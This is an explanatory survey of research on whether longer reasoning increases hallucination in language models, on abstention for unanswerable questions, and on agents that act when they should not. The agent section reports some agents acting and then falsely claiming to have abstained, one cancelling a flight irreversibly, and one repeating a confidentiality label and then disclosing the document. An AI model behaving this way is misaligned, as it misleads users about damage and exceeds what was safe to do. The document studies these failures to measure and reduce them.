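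The researchers varied the amount of reasoning in three ways, depending on what each model allowed:

- For six models, including GPT-5, Grok-3 mini and OpenAI's open model gpt-oss-20b, they changed the reasoning effort setting.
- For Gemini 2.5 Flash, Gemini 2.5 Pro and Claude Sonnet 4, they changed the thinking budget, which guides how many tokens the model spends on reasoning.
- For five open models from the R1-Distill and Qwen3 families, they added "Wait" when the model tried to stop reasoning, up to 12 times.

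The researchers told most models to answer only when sure and otherwise to say "I don't know". With this instruction, GPT-5 mini and Claude Sonnet 4 declined more than 80% of the questions, so the researchers removed it for those two. Another model graded each response as right, wrong or not attempted. The error figures below are shares of all questions, unlike AA-Omniscience's hallucination rate, which excludes the questions a model got right.

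For most models, more reasoning improved accuracy little or not at all. o4-mini wrote more than eight times as many reasoning tokens at high effort as at low, but its accuracy was almost the same on all three tests. The two Gemini models gained over 6 points on SimpleQA when their reasoning budget rose from 256 to 1,024 tokens, because the smallest budget often ended their reasoning too early. Raising the budget to 2,048 tokens did not improve accuracy further.

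Wrong answers changed much more. The table shows the changes on SimpleQA for seven of the models:

| Model | Increase in reasoning | Change in wrong answers |
|---|---|---|
| gpt-oss-20b | Low to high effort | +25 points |
| GPT-5 mini | About 300 to 3,300 tokens | Over +15 points |
| o3-mini | Low to high effort | +12 points |
| GPT-5 | Low to high effort | +9 points |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | Larger thinking budget | Over +5 points |
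| Grok-3 mini | Low to high effort | −4.4 points |
| R1-Distill-Qwen-14B | About 530 to 1,580 tokens | Over −12 points |

Grok-3 mini and R1-Distill-Qwen-14B also made fewer errors on the other two tests when they reasoned more. R1-Distill-Qwen-14B still gave more wrong answers than some smaller open models, such as Qwen3-8B. Most models not in the table showed no consistent trend.

### Willingness to answer

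To find out where the changes came from, Zhao and colleagues compared each model's responses to the same questions at two levels of reasoning effort, keeping only the questions it answered wrongly at one level but not the other. For gpt-oss-20b on SimpleQA, 95.0% of the new errors at high effort were on questions it had declined at low effort, and the other 5.0% were on questions it had answered correctly. For Grok-3 mini, 93.1% of the errors that disappeared at high effort became abstentions, and 6.9% became correct answers. For R1-Distill-Qwen-14B, 88.8% of such errors became abstentions.

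More reasoning therefore mostly changed how often these models answered: some answered more often and others less often. This breakdown omits questions that a model newly answered correctly, so it does not show on its own that the extra answers were mostly wrong. But accuracy hardly rose, so few of them can have been right.

The scoring rule affects how bad this looks. Zhao and colleagues also report an F-score, which combines accuracy on all questions with accuracy on attempted ones. With c right answers, i wrong ones and n abstentions,

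F = 2c / (2c + 2i + n)

GPT-5's F-score on SimpleQA stayed at about 52% as its reasoning grew tenfold. An extra answer raises the F-score if its chance of being right is above half the current score, or 26% here. So if extra answers leave the score unchanged, about a quarter of them must be right. Those same answers would lower GPT-5's score under a penalty of λ = 1, which requires a chance above 50% for an answer to help.

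### How a guess becomes a false memory

One of the questions asked when John Mylopoulos, a computer scientist at the University of Toronto, became a fellow of AAAI, an AI society. The correct year is 1993. At low effort, gpt-oss-20b considered 2011, 2012 and 2014, noted that it was uncertain and declined. At high effort, its reasoning went roughly like this:

1. It suggested 2008, 2004 and 2005, with question marks.
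2. It stated that AAAI named its first fellows in 2001, which is false and rules out the correct year.
3. It wrote that AAAI had recognised Mylopoulos "maybe in 2005".
4. It claimed to recall reading a sentence that gave 2005.
5. It supposed that his CV might list the fellowship under 2005, and took this as support.
6. It claimed that the list of fellows on AAAI's website included him for 2005.
7. It declared itself "fairly sure" and answered 2005.

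The model had no access to the CV or the website, so it made up all this evidence. It probably settled on 2005 because every sentence it wrote became input for later passes, and once the text contained several apparent sources for that year, 2005 became the most probable continuation. Zhao and colleagues compare this to confirmation bias, the human tendency to look for support for what one already believes.

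Gemini 2.5 Flash did something similar when asked for the amount of Jeffrey Epstein's bond in July 2006. With a budget of 256 tokens, it declined to answer. With 512, the summary of its reasoning described an imaginary search in which CNN and *The New York Times* both gave $2 million. The correct figure was $3,000. When gpt-oss-20b was asked to find a game released ten years before *Tiny Tina's Wonderlands*, it briefly paired the right years, 2012 and 2022, but dismissed them and returned to its earlier belief that *Wonderlands* came out in 2024.

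The researchers also measured where gpt-oss-20b's final wrong answer first appears in its reasoning on SimpleQA. On average, this was 45.7% of the way through at low effort and 17.2% at high effort. They conclude that wrong answers appear earlier with more reasoning, but this is true only as a share of the reasoning's length. In a chain eight times as long, the 17.2% point comes after about three times as many tokens as the 45.7% point in the shorter chain. The clearer difference is that at high effort the model writes much more after first mentioning the wrong answer, and often repeats it.

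Gekhman, Aharoni and colleagues (2026) provide larger-scale evidence in *Thinking to Recall* that invented details do harm. They sampled 100 reasoned answers per question from Gemini 2.5 Flash and used a model with web search to check the facts in the reasoning. On SimpleQA-Verified, a corrected subset of SimpleQA, 41.4% of the answers were right when all the checked facts were true and 26.4% when at least one was false. On EntityQuestions, a set of simple factual questions, the figures were 71.1% and 32.2%.

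Hard questions could cause both false details and wrong answers, so the researchers also compared reasoning chains for the same question. They plotted each question's success rate with false details against its rate without them. The slope was 0.84 on one test and 0.86 on the other, where 1 would mean no difference. Difficulty therefore explains much, but not all, of the gap. This comparison does not prove that the false details caused the wrong answers, because a chain that happens to start well may produce both true details and a right answer.

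### Why computation cannot supply an arbitrary fact

Zhao and colleagues give a mathematical reason why longer reasoning adds so little accuracy. For a birthday, the argument goes as follows:

1. The true date A is equally likely to be any of m dates, and other facts reveal nothing about it.
2. Training produces a model M. Anything the model has learned about A is in M.
3. The model produces its reasoning T from the question and M alone, so T can depend on A only through M.
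4. The final answer R depends on A only through T.
5. By the data-processing inequality, a standard result in information theory, none of these steps can add information about A:

I(A; R) ≤ I(A; T) ≤ I(A; M)

Here I is mutual information, the number of bits by which knowing one quantity reduces uncertainty about the other. The argument also covers sampling many answers and taking a vote, since the samples come from the same model.

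Fano's inequality turns this into a limit on accuracy. In bits,

probability of a right answer ≤ (I(A; M) + 1) / log₂ m

With 365 possible dates, log₂ m is about 8.5. The table compares this limit with the best accuracy a model could actually achieve:

| What the model has learned | Information | Fano limit | Best achievable accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing about the date | 0 bits | 12% | 0.3% |
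| The month | 3.6 bits | 54% | 3.3% |
| The full date | 8.5 bits | 100% | 100% |

The Fano limit is loose for birthdays. If the model has learned nothing about a person's birthday, its answer is unrelated to the true date and has exactly a 1 in 365 chance of being right, however the model arrived at it.

The argument directly limits only the number of right answers. But if accuracy cannot rise, a model that answers more questions must make more errors. A model that answers 20 out of 100 questions about unknown birthdays will get nearly all 20 wrong, and if it answers 60, it will get nearly all 60 wrong. The theory does not predict that longer reasoning will make a model answer more often. Experiments found this effect, but Grok-3 mini answered less often when it reasoned longer.

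The theorem is also compatible with reasoning improving abstention. Whether a model has learned a date is a fact about the model, so reasoning could reveal it without any information about the date itself. A person who tries to remember a name and can't learns that they may not know it. Similarly, if a model's candidate dates keep changing as it reasons, that could be a sign that it hasn't learned the date.

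Repeated sampling gives some evidence of this. Zhao and colleagues had five models answer each question up to 15 times with reasoning, then took each model's majority answer. Accuracy rose consistently only for Gemini 2.5 Flash, but wrong answers became less common for all five models, falling by 8 points for GPT-5 mini. Of the SimpleQA errors that the vote removed for GPT-5 mini, 73.9% became abstentions and the rest became right answers. One probable reason is that wrong guesses split the vote, while every "I don't know" counts towards the same result.

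More reasoning helps when the model can look up the facts it lacks. The researchers gave GPT-5 mini 200 questions from BrowseComp-Plus, which tests the ability to find obscure information, with and without a search tool. With search, more reasoning raised accuracy from 41.2% to 53.0% and cut the rate of wrong answers from 16.6% to 8.0%. Without search, using nearly 20 times as many reasoning tokens left accuracy unchanged and raised the rate of wrong answers by over 10 percentage points.

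### Facts the model has stored but cannot recall at once

The limit depends on what the model has learned, which may be much more than it can produce immediately. Calderon, Ben-David and colleagues (2026), in *Empty Shelves or Lost Keys?*, tried to separate the two using 2,150 facts from Wikipedia and 13 models. They counted a fact as stored if a model could usually supply it without reasoning when given the preceding text of the article. They counted it as known if the model could also answer four separate questions about it, two of which asked about it in reverse. For example, a model might give the venue of Oasis's first gig but fail to name the band that played its first gig at the Boardwalk club.

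The frontier models Gemini 3 Pro and GPT-5 had stored 95% to 98% of the facts. They failed to recall about a quarter to a third of all the facts without reasoning, and 11% to 12% with it. Reasoning models recovered 40% to 65% of the stored facts that they could not recall at once, but only 5% to 20% of the facts they had not stored. They may have inferred or guessed some of the facts in the second group, and the storage test may have missed others that they had in fact stored.

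These results support treating a model's failure to answer at once as a missing procedure, rather than a missing fact, when the model has stored the fact and can recall it by reasoning. However, facts from Wikipedia are fairly prominent, so the high storage rates may not apply to facts such as the birthday of someone few texts mention.

Gekhman and colleagues investigated how reasoning helps with such questions, most of which need no intermediate steps. In one experiment they replaced Gemini 2.5 Flash's reasoning with "Let me think." repeated to the same length. Accuracy rose from 20.6% without reasoning to 26.2% on SimpleQA-Verified, and from 45.7% to 55.4% on EntityQuestions. Writing the phrase only once helped less, so the extra passes through the model seem to be useful even when the text adds no information. On SimpleQA-Verified, the benefit increased up to about 2,048 tokens of filler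 and then declined.

The content of the reasoning helps too. Asked for the tenth king of Nepal, the model gave the wrong name without reasoning, but with reasoning it listed the kings in order and correctly named Birendra. The researchers then turned reasoning off and put the list in the prompt, leaving out the statement that gave the answer, and the model was right again. When they replaced the list with meaningless text of similar length, it named the seventh king. Across both sets of questions, lists of recalled facts helped considerably more than meaningless text. Recalling related facts can therefore lead a model to a stored answer and help it rule out other candidates, but only if those facts are correct.

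Models may also be worse at reasoning to recall facts than they could be. In *Improving Parametric Knowledge Access in Reasoning Language Models*, Ma and Hewitt (2026) found that adding "think step-by-step" to the prompt raised gpt-oss-20b's recall scores by 1.1 points on TriviaQA and 1.3 on Natural Questions, another factual test, but did not help on mathematics. They hypothesize that reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards has already trained models to reason well about mathematics but not about recall.

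### Turning reasoning on and adding more

The studies conflict less than their titles suggest, because turning reasoning on is a different change from extending it. Zhao and colleagues also compared six models with little or no reasoning and with a modest amount, usually a few hundred tokens. On SimpleQA, the results were:

| Model | Right | Wrong | Declined |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 20.1% → 41.4% | 24.5% → 14.9% | 55.4% → 43.7% |
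| GPT-5 mini | 15.0% → 22.1% | 82.4% → 40.6% | 2.6% → 37.3% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 12.6% → 22.4% | 29.1% → 48.1% | 58.3% → 29.5% |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 23.0% → 25.9% | 37.5% → 46.3% | 39.5% → 27.8% |
| Qwen3-8B | 3.8% → 3.3% | 77.1% → 30.0% | 19.1% → 66.7% |
| Qwen3-14B | 4.0% → 3.4% | 48.6% → 33.1% | 47.4% → 63.5% |

With reasoning on, GPT-5 doubled its accuracy, which suggests that it had stored many of these facts but needed reasoning to recall them. The Qwen3 models recalled no more facts, but they benefited through better abstention, declining many more questions and making far fewer errors. Gemini 2.5 Flash answered many more questions, but about 70% of its answers were wrong with reasoning on or off.

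GPT-5's wrong answers fell from 24.5% of the questions with minimal reasoning to 14.9% with low effort, then rose to about 24% with high effort. High effort still produced about twice as many right answers as minimal reasoning. The model may need only a few hundred tokens to recall most of the facts it can, so the questions that remain are increasingly about facts it doesn't have. Longer reasoning about those questions gives it more chances to settle on a guess.

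### OpenAI's figures for o3, o4-mini and GPT-5

OpenAI's reports from 2025 seem to disagree about whether reasoning models hallucinate more. In April of that year, OpenAI's system card for o3 and o4-mini gave these results on SimpleQA and PersonQA, a set of questions about people:

| Measure | o1 | o3 | o4-mini |
|---|---|---|---|
| SimpleQA accuracy | 47% | 49% | 20% |
| SimpleQA hallucination rate | 44% | 51% | 79% |
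| PersonQA accuracy | 47% | 59% | 36% |
| PersonQA hallucination rate | 16% | 33% | 48% |

OpenAI attributed o4-mini's poor results to its size, since smaller models know less. It said that o3 made more claims overall than o1, both right and wrong, and that finding the cause would take more research. If the rates of right and wrong answers are both shares of all questions, o3 answered 92% of PersonQA and o1 answered 63%, with o3 giving 12 more right answers and 17 more wrong ones per 100 questions. All three are reasoning models, so the table does not show how reasoning itself affects errors.

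In September 2025, Kalai and colleagues wrote on OpenAI's website that GPT-5 hallucinates significantly less than earlier models, especially when reasoning. OpenAI's *Introducing GPT‑5* (2025) reports that GPT-5's responses with thinking were about 80% less likely than o3's to contain a factual error. In that test, the models could search the web for facts they lacked, and the prompts were typical of what people ask ChatGPT, so they probably required fewer obscure facts than SimpleQA does. Without thinking, GPT-5's responses were about 45% less likely than GPT-4o's to contain an error. The two percentages use different baselines, so comparing them does not isolate the effect of thinking.

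Kalai and colleagues also compared two small reasoning models on SimpleQA. The newer gpt-5-thinking-mini got 22% right and 26% wrong and declined 52%. The older o4-mini got 24% right and 75% wrong and declined 1%. The newer model didn't know more, but it made far fewer errors, mainly because it abstained more often. Both models reason, so a change in training is a more likely cause of the difference than reasoning itself.

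### Effort settings on 2026 models

Zhao and colleagues tested models from 2025, and newer ones may respond differently to extra effort. Artificial Analysis lists AA-Omniscience results, without search, for some 2026 models at more than one effort setting. In one set of results, GPT-5.5 got 56% right at high effort and 57% at xhigh, the next level up. Claude Fable 5.1 went from 66% at xhigh to 67% at max on the original questions, and from 67% to 68% on version 1.1.

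In Artificial Analysis' results, Claude Opus 5's accuracy rose from 60% at xhigh effort to 61% at max, and its score, which is right answers minus wrong ones, rose from 35 to 37. Its wrong answers therefore fell from about 25% to 24%, so the extra effort did not make it guess more. But GPT-6 Astra's score in the same results fell from 44 at high effort to 43 at xhigh.

Differences of one or two points could be due to chance, though accuracy was slightly higher at the higher setting for all three models with published figures. These comparisons cover only the top settings, where the models already reason at length. They fit the finding that accuracy levels off, but they cannot show whether moving from low to high effort still adds as many wrong answers as it did for gpt-oss-20b. Hallucination rates varied much more between models than between top settings. Opus 5's rate was about 62% at both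 settings, while the rates for GPT-5.6 Sol and GPT-6 Astra differed by 41 points at max effort.

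## Reasoning about questions that cannot be answered as asked

The largest experiment on questions that cannot be answered as asked, such as one that uses ⊗ without defining it, found in 2025 that reasoning models were worse at declining them. We might expect reasoning models to be better at this, because although reasoning cannot supply the missing definition, writing out the steps should reveal that it is missing as soon as the model tries to work out 1⊗2.

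### AbstentionBench

Kirichenko, Ibrahim and colleagues (2025), in *AbstentionBench*, brought together 20 datasets with more than 35,000 unanswerable questions and tested 20 models. They grouped the questions into six scenarios, illustrated here with simple examples:

| Scenario | Why there is no definite answer | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Answer unknown | Nobody has established it | How many dinosaurs ever lived? |
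| False premise | The question assumes something untrue | Which planet did Marie Curie discover? |
| Stale | The answer may have changed since training | Who holds the world record now? |
| Subjective | It depends on taste or experience | Is Paris more beautiful than Rome? |
| Underspecified context | The background lacks a detail | What is 1⊗2? |
| Underspecified intent | The user's meaning is unclear | How far is it to Springfield? |

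An average over all six scenarios mixes different problems. False premises and the two kinds of underspecification involve missing conditions, while stale and unknown answers are closer to missing facts.

Most of the datasets already existed, but Kirichenko and colleagues made three from GSM8K, GPQA (graduate-level science) and the mathematics parts of MMLU. They picked problems that give background before the final question and paired each with a copy that omits the background. "A baker makes 48 rolls and sells half of them. How many are left?" would become "How many are left?" This flaw is less subtle than a missing definition of ⊗, and a model that answers has to invent nearly the whole problem.

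Another model, Llama 3.1 8B, judged whether each response was an abstention. It agreed with human labels on 88% of a sample. If it makes mistakes equally often in both directions, a true abstention rate of r appears as

0.88 × r + 0.12 × (1 − r) = 0.12 + 0.76 × r

Errors of this kind shrink the differences between models by about a quarter, so they cannot create a difference. Errors that are more common for some models than others could create one, and the human-labelled sample cannot rule this out for reasoning models because it came from GPT-4o and Llama 3.1 70B, which are not reasoning models.

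The judge counted a response as abstention if it said "I don't know", expressed uncertainty, added a caveat or answered only part of the question. Even by this generous standard, results ranged from nearly perfect on one set of questions with unknown answers to nearly zero on MediQ, a set of medical questions. Llama models with 8, 70 and 405 billion parameters abstained about equally well. GPT-4o and Qwen2.5-32B had the best averages, ahead of the reasoning model o1.

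### The effect of reasoning training

To isolate the effect of reasoning, Kirichenko and colleagues compared two reasoning models with the ordinary models they were built from: s1.1 with Qwen2.5-32B, and R1-Distill-Llama-70B with Llama 3.3 70B. On questions where they should have abstained, the reasoning models did so 24% less on average. They were worse at abstaining even in mathematics and science, where reasoning had made them more accurate on answerable questions. With only two pairs of models, the 24% is weak evidence about reasoning models in general.

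The researchers also cut off s1.1's reasoning after 512, 768, 1,024, 2,048 or 4,096 tokens and made it answer. Accuracy on answerable questions rose with longer limits. Abstention did not improve on the GSM8K questions without background, and it fell on UMWP, a set of unanswerable word problems. R1-Distill showed the same trend, but raising o1's reasoning effort gave mixed results.

The checkpoints published after each training stage of Tülu 3, an open family of models, show when the change happens. The first stage trained the model to imitate good answers, the second used preferences between pairs of answers, and the last was reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards. Abstention improved in most scenarios during the first two stages and got worse in the last. For questions with underspecified context, however, it had already dropped sharply in the first stage.

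A system prompt describing when a model should not answer made both ordinary and reasoning models abstain more often, with few extra abstentions on sound questions. So the models could decline more of these questions than they did by default. Their written reasoning also supports this. The judge found more expressions of uncertainty when it read the reasoning as well as the answers, but the models still gave definite answers after expressing that uncertainty.

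### Noticing the flaw and answering anyway

Liu and colleagues, who give the ⊗ question as an example, studied this mismatch in five reasoning models. They sampled 1,000 flawed problems from Synthetic Unanswerable Math. Song, Shi and Zhao made this dataset by altering problems, mostly from competitions, for example by deleting key information. Liu and colleagues told the models to assume nothing beyond the question and, if information was missing, to reply "I don't know" and give a reason. Each model could use up to 10,000 tokens.

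| Model | Declined | Made-up answer | No conclusion within the limit |
|---|---|---|---|
| R1-Distill-Llama-8B | 18% | 29% | 53% |
| R1-Distill-Qwen-7B | 22% | 23% | 54% |
| R1-Distill-Qwen-14B | 35% | 27% | 38% |
| Qwen3-8B | 45% | 19% | 36% |
| Qwen3-14B | 52% | 17% | 31% |

The ⊗ question produced all three outcomes. In one response, the model wrote that ⊗ combines two numbers "by adding them", as if the question had defined it that way, and answered 0. In another, it kept returning to the sentence that introduces ⊗. Its reasoning turned to whether information might be missing, then to whether the operation was associative, and never finished. AbstentionBench forced an answer after about 4,000 tokens of reasoning, so it would not have recorded this as a separate kind of failure.

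To test whether the models had detected the flaws, Liu and colleagues interrupted the unsuccessful attempts at many points and asked for an immediate answer. Qwen3-14B correctly answered "I don't know" at least once on 67% of the problems it never finished and 40% of those for which it made up an answer. But averaged over all the interruptions, it gave that answer only 15% and 18% of the time, respectively, so it detected the flaws only intermittently.

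The models also had to explain at each interruption why the problem was unanswerable, and Qwen3-14B managed this for over 98% of the problems. The request reveals that the problem is unanswerable, so this result shows only that the model can find a flaw when told there is one. Probes give better evidence that models recognize flaws unprompted. Probes trained on activations during reasoning separated flawed from sound problems more accurately as the reasoning went on, and for most models their accuracy passed 80% by the end.

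The remedy that Liu and colleagues propose uses such a probe:

1. After each segment of reasoning, the probe estimates the probability that the question is unanswerable.
2. If this exceeds a threshold, the software inserts a warning that information may be missing, with a strict instruction to say "I don't know" instead of guessing.
3. The software then ends the reasoning, and the model gives its final answer.

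On a separate test set, abstention on flawed problems rose from 21% to 74% for R1-Distill-Qwen-7B and from 54% to 78% for Qwen3-14B, while accuracy on sound problems fell by 2.5 and 1.5 points, respectively. R1-Distill-Qwen-7B gave the right reason on only 62% of the flawed problems, so some of its abstentions did not show understanding. The instruction was necessary, because when the software ended the reasoning without it, R1-Distill-Qwen-7B's made-up answers rose from 25% to 35%.

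### From detection to abstention

A model can fail on a flawed question because it misses the flaw or because it detects the flaw and answers regardless. Gu, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Bridging the Detection-to-Abstention Gap in Reasoning Models under Insufficient Information*, measured the two separately. A language model read each chain of reasoning and decided whether it mentioned missing or ambiguous information. The overall abstention rate is then a product:

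abstention rate = detection rate × share of detected flaws that lead to abstention

R1-Distill-Qwen-14B mentioned the flaw in 45.3% of the flawed questions and declined to answer 41.1% of those, so it did both for 18.6% of the flawed questions.

Gu and colleagues' remedy, Judge-Then-Solve, trains a model to first check the information it has and write a verdict of "answerable" or "unanswerable". If the verdict is "unanswerable", the model must stop and abstain. They compared this with prompting the same model, without the training, to check for missing information before reasoning.

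| Model | Method | Flaws detected | Detected flaws that led to abstention | Overall abstention |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| R1-Distill-Qwen-14B | None | 45.3% | 41.1% | 18.6% |
| | Prompt | 56.5% | 93.3% | 52.7% |
| | Judge-Then-Solve | 88.7% | 99.8% | 88.5% |
| Qwen3-30B | None | 52.9% | 40.0% | 21.1% |
| | Prompt | 72.8% | 90.4% | 65.8% |
| | Judge-Then-Solve | 72.9% | 99.3% | 72.4% |

Judge-Then-Solve nearly closed the gap between detection and abstention, partly because of its format: a model that has already written "unanswerable" has little left to do except abstain. For Qwen3-30B, detection was no better than with the prompt, and the model still missed 27% of the flaws. Responses to flawed questions also became much shorter, falling from about 2,800 tokens to 340 for Qwen3-30B.

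The method also makes models decline some sound questions. R1-Distill-Qwen-14B answered 100% of these before training and 92.4% after, and the share it answered correctly fell from 91.8% to 86.8%. If both measures are shares of all sound questions, the share it answered wrongly also fell, from 8.2% to 5.6%. With a penalty of λ = 1 for a wrong answer, training lowers the score by 0.024 points per sound question and raises it by 0.70 per flawed one, so it raises the overall score if more than about 3% of the questions are flawed.

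### Stopping when doubts accumulate

Another approach needs no training and no access to activations, only the written reasoning. Xie, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Statistical Early Stopping for Reasoning Models*, compared reasoning about sound and flawed GSM8K problems and extracted 102 expressions typical of flawed ones, such as "impossible to determine" and "without the details". General signs of hesitation went into separate lists that the main method does not use. One of their stopping rules works as follows:

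1. Run the model on sound problems. After every 250 tokens, divide the number of these expressions so far by the number of tokens so far.
2. Record the highest value that each chain of reasoning reaches.
3. Set a threshold that only a chosen share of these chains exceed, such as 5%.
4. On a new question, stop the reasoning as soon as the value passes the threshold.

For example, three such expressions in the first 250 tokens give a value of 3/250 = 0.012. The method is conformal, like the hospital's threshold earlier, and has the same kind of guarantee. Calibration requires no flawed questions, which is useful because developers cannot foresee every way a question might be flawed.

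Xie and colleagues calibrated the rule on GSM8K and tested it on four sets of mathematics questions, averaging the results over 12 reasoning models. They compared it with a rule that stops any reasoning above a certain length.

| Test | Expressions: flawed stopped | Expressions: sound stopped | Length: flawed stopped | Length: sound stopped |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GSM-MC | 70.9% | 5.4% | 32.2% | 4.5% |
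| UMWP | 48.7% | 5.5% | 8.6% | 0.6% |
| MiP | 73.4% | 3.2% | 61.5% | 20.7% |
| MMLU mathematics | 75.3% | 2.6% | 39.9% | 12.9% |

The rule did worst on UMWP, where much of the reasoning ended before the first check at 250 tokens. But it handled unfamiliar questions better than a probe of the kind that Liu and colleagues use. With a threshold calibrated on GSM8K, that probe stopped Qwen3-14B on about 40% of the sound questions in MiP and MMLU, while the expression-based rule stopped it on about 6%.

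Even a low rate of false alarms matters when flawed questions are rare. Suppose 100 of 10,000 questions are flawed. At the rates for MiP, the rule would stop about 73 of the flawed questions and 318 of the 9,900 sound ones, so about four in five stops would be mistakes. A developer might prefer that the model recheck the question or ask the user instead of declining at once. The rule also needs the full text of the reasoning. OpenAI's models return only a summary, so outside developers cannot use the rule in this form with those models.

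### Why models answer after noticing a flaw

One explanation is that training rewards definite answers. Reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards normally uses questions with known answers, so a guess is sometimes rewarded but "I don't know" never is. Two findings support this explanation. Tülu 3's abstention declined during this stage of training, and Gu and colleagues raised Qwen3-30B's abstention rate from 21% to 64% by including flawed questions in the training and rewarding abstention on them. But rewards cannot be the only cause. Tülu 3 had already become worse at handling underspecified context when it was only being trained to imitate answers, and R1-Distill also learned to reason by imitation.

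Models may also have learned to assume that test questions are solvable. Nearly every mathematics problem in textbooks and competitions has a solution, so when a problem seems to lack something, the most likely explanation is that the reader has missed it. Similarly, most of the stopping rule's alarms were false because flaws were rare. A model that mentions a gap and carries on may be following a policy that suits its training data but not a test full of flawed questions. This would also explain the constant rereading of the ⊗ question.

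If so, telling a model that questions may be flawed should help. Gu and colleagues' prompt roughly tripled abstention in both models. Xie and colleagues had much less success with two other prompts, which asked models to answer only if confident or to be critical of unreasonable problems. On GSM-MC, abstention stayed between 5% and 7% with or without them, but on MMLU mathematics it rose from 0.5% to 12% with one and 15% with the other. An instruction to check for missing information may work better than a general request for caution, but the studies also used different models and questions.

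A more favourable explanation is that models fill gaps to be helpful. People often leave out details and expect the listener to supply them. But a helpful model would state its assumption, and in the published failures models often don't. In one, the model added a $9.99 handling charge that the question never mentioned and used it to calculate a saving. Liu and colleagues also explicitly forbade assumptions. AbstentionBench counts caveats as abstention, so an answer that clearly stated its assumption would probably have passed there. Helpfulness therefore explains few of the measured failures, though it may explain much of what models do in ordinary conversation.

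The explanations based on rewards and on assumed solvability are compatible, since rewarding answers to solvable questions can teach a model to assume that questions are solvable. The studies so far do not show how much of this assumption comes from rewards and how much from the training text.

### When to state an assumption and answer

Answering with a stated assumption is often more useful than declining. Someone who asks for the time difference between Paris and Washington is much more likely to mean the capital than the state, so a model can give the difference for Washington, D.C. and say that it assumed this meaning.

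The threshold rule helps to show why stating the assumption matters. Suppose a model has an 80% chance of having understood the question correctly, and an unnoticed mistake carries a penalty of 9. A silent guess has an expected score of

0.8 − 9 × 0.2 = −1

If the model states its assumption, the user can usually spot a wrong one and ask again. If this reduces the penalty to 1, the expected score rises to 0.8 − 0.2 = 0.6, compared with 0 for declining.

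This works only when one reading is much more probable than the others and the user can recognise a wrong one. Nothing in the ⊗ question favours one definition over another, so the model should ask what the symbol means. In other cases it can answer without assuming anything. Kirichenko and colleagues give the example of a dog owner who asks how much prednisone to give when the prescription is 5 mg per kilogram. A model can explain that the dose depends on the dog's weight and ask for it, but should not guess the weight, because an overdose could do harm before anyone noticed the mistake.

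Benchmarks differ in how they score answers that rest on a stated assumption. Liu and colleagues counted only "I don't know" as abstention, so a model that answered "0, assuming ⊗ means addition" would have failed. A difference in abstention rates between benchmarks can therefore reflect the scoring as much as the models.

### Tools that do not exist

The missing condition may also be a tool. An agent is a model that acts through tools, such as a search engine or a booking system. If a user asks for the current time in a town and the agent has no clock, it should say that it cannot tell. In *The Reasoning Trap*, Yin, Sha and colleagues (2025) tested this with requests based on 296 tools. In one test the model had no tools, and in the other it had only an irrelevant one, such as a calculator for a question about the weather. They counted inventing a tool or using the irrelevant one as a hallucination.

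Researchers used reinforcement learning to train two versions of Qwen2.5-7B to use tools, one that reasoned before each tool call and one that did not. The two versions had the same training data and rewards.

| Version | Hallucination with no tool | Hallucination with an irrelevant tool | Score on the training task |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before training | 34.8% | 54.7% | 0.22 |
| Trained to call tools directly | 41.4% | 63.6% | 0.28 |
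| Trained to think, then call | 90.2% | 100% | 0.45 |

Yin and colleagues conclude that the increase is associated with the reasoning step more than with reinforcement learning in general. But the version that reasoned also learned the task much better, as the last column shows, so it may have called tools everywhere because it had learned more thoroughly that calling them earns rewards. Training on GSM8K problems, which involve no tools, also increased hallucination, so practice with tools is not the only cause.

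Switching reasoning on in a finished model had a much smaller effect. For Qwen3-8B, the rate rose from 4.1% to 5.4% with no tool, which is about four more responses out of 296, and from 36.2% to 56.8% with an irrelevant tool. For Qwen3-32B, it rose from 5.1% to 8.8% with no tool and from 46.6% to 50.7% with an irrelevant tool. In the irrelevant-tool test, the system prompt for reasoning models also included an instruction to think and then call functions, which may have encouraged some of the calls.

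The remedies had limited success. When the trained Qwen2.5 model had no tool, telling it to use only the tools provided reduced its hallucination rate from 90.2% to 87.5%. Training it to prefer honest responses reduced the rate to 55.8%, but its score on the original task fell from 0.45 to 0.34.

### Agents that should not act

An agent can do damage before it says anything to the user. *AGENTABSTAIN* (Liu, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of a user who asks an agent to cancel a flight and book a window seat on the next one. Some agents cancelled the flight first and then found no suitable seat. They correctly reported that the rebooking had failed, but the user had already lost the original reservation.

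The AgentAbstain benchmark has 263 pairs of tasks in simulated environments. In each pair, one version is sound and the other differs by a single change that makes it wrong to act, such as a missing detail, a contradiction or a broken tool. An agent passes only if it acts in the sound version and declines or asks for clarification in the other. Agents that always act or always decline score zero. An agent that acts at random with probability p passes p(1 − p) of the pairs, which is at most 25%.

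Of the 17 models tested, Gemini 3.1 Pro did best, passing 59.5% of the pairs, followed by Claude Opus 4.7 with 59.4% and Claude Sonnet 4.6 with 53.4%. GPT-5.5 passed 52.5% and GPT-4o passed 33.0%. On average, models handled 80.6% of the sound tasks correctly but 59.1% of the flawed ones. Opus 4.7 was the only model that did better on the flawed tasks than on the sound ones.

When they should have abstained, the agents behaved in four ways:

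| Behaviour | Share of flawed tasks |
|---|---|
| Declined or asked, and did not act | 59.9% |
| Did not act, but did not explain why | 17.8% |
| Went ahead without declining | 19.7% |
| Acted, then claimed to have abstained | 2.6% |

The last kind is rare but especially harmful, because the user has no reason to check for damage. Agents were no more careful with tasks that would change something, such as sending money, than with requests for information.

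Agents also sometimes notice a problem without declining the task. In some tasks, the flaw became visible only while the agent was working. In 74% of the failures on these tasks, the relevant warning appeared in a tool's output before the agent went on. Agents may have overlooked some of these warnings, but not all of them. GPT-5.4, for example, repeated a label marking a document as confidential and then wrote out the document's contents.

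### Whether newer models still fail

Many of these results concern models from 2024 and 2025, and findings about language models often weaken as newer models are released. In *The shelf life of LLM findings*, Queen and Zou (2026) used 20 models released between July 2024 and September 2026 to repeat the tests behind 50 widely cited findings. They fitted a trend to each effect and estimated how much of it remained at the end of September 2026. For 44% of the findings, a fifth or less of the original effect remained. Another 34% had weakened less than this, 16% persisted and 6% had become stronger.

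*Nature* covered the retest in November 2026. According to a summary of that coverage, UA.News' *New AI models have almost stopped inventing academic references*, the traits that mostly disappeared had lasted an average of about 16 months after researchers published descriptions of them. Models stopped overcomplicating simple mathematics problems within about a month and a half of the habit being described. AbstentionBench dates from mid-2025, so by December 2026 it was older than the 16-month average.

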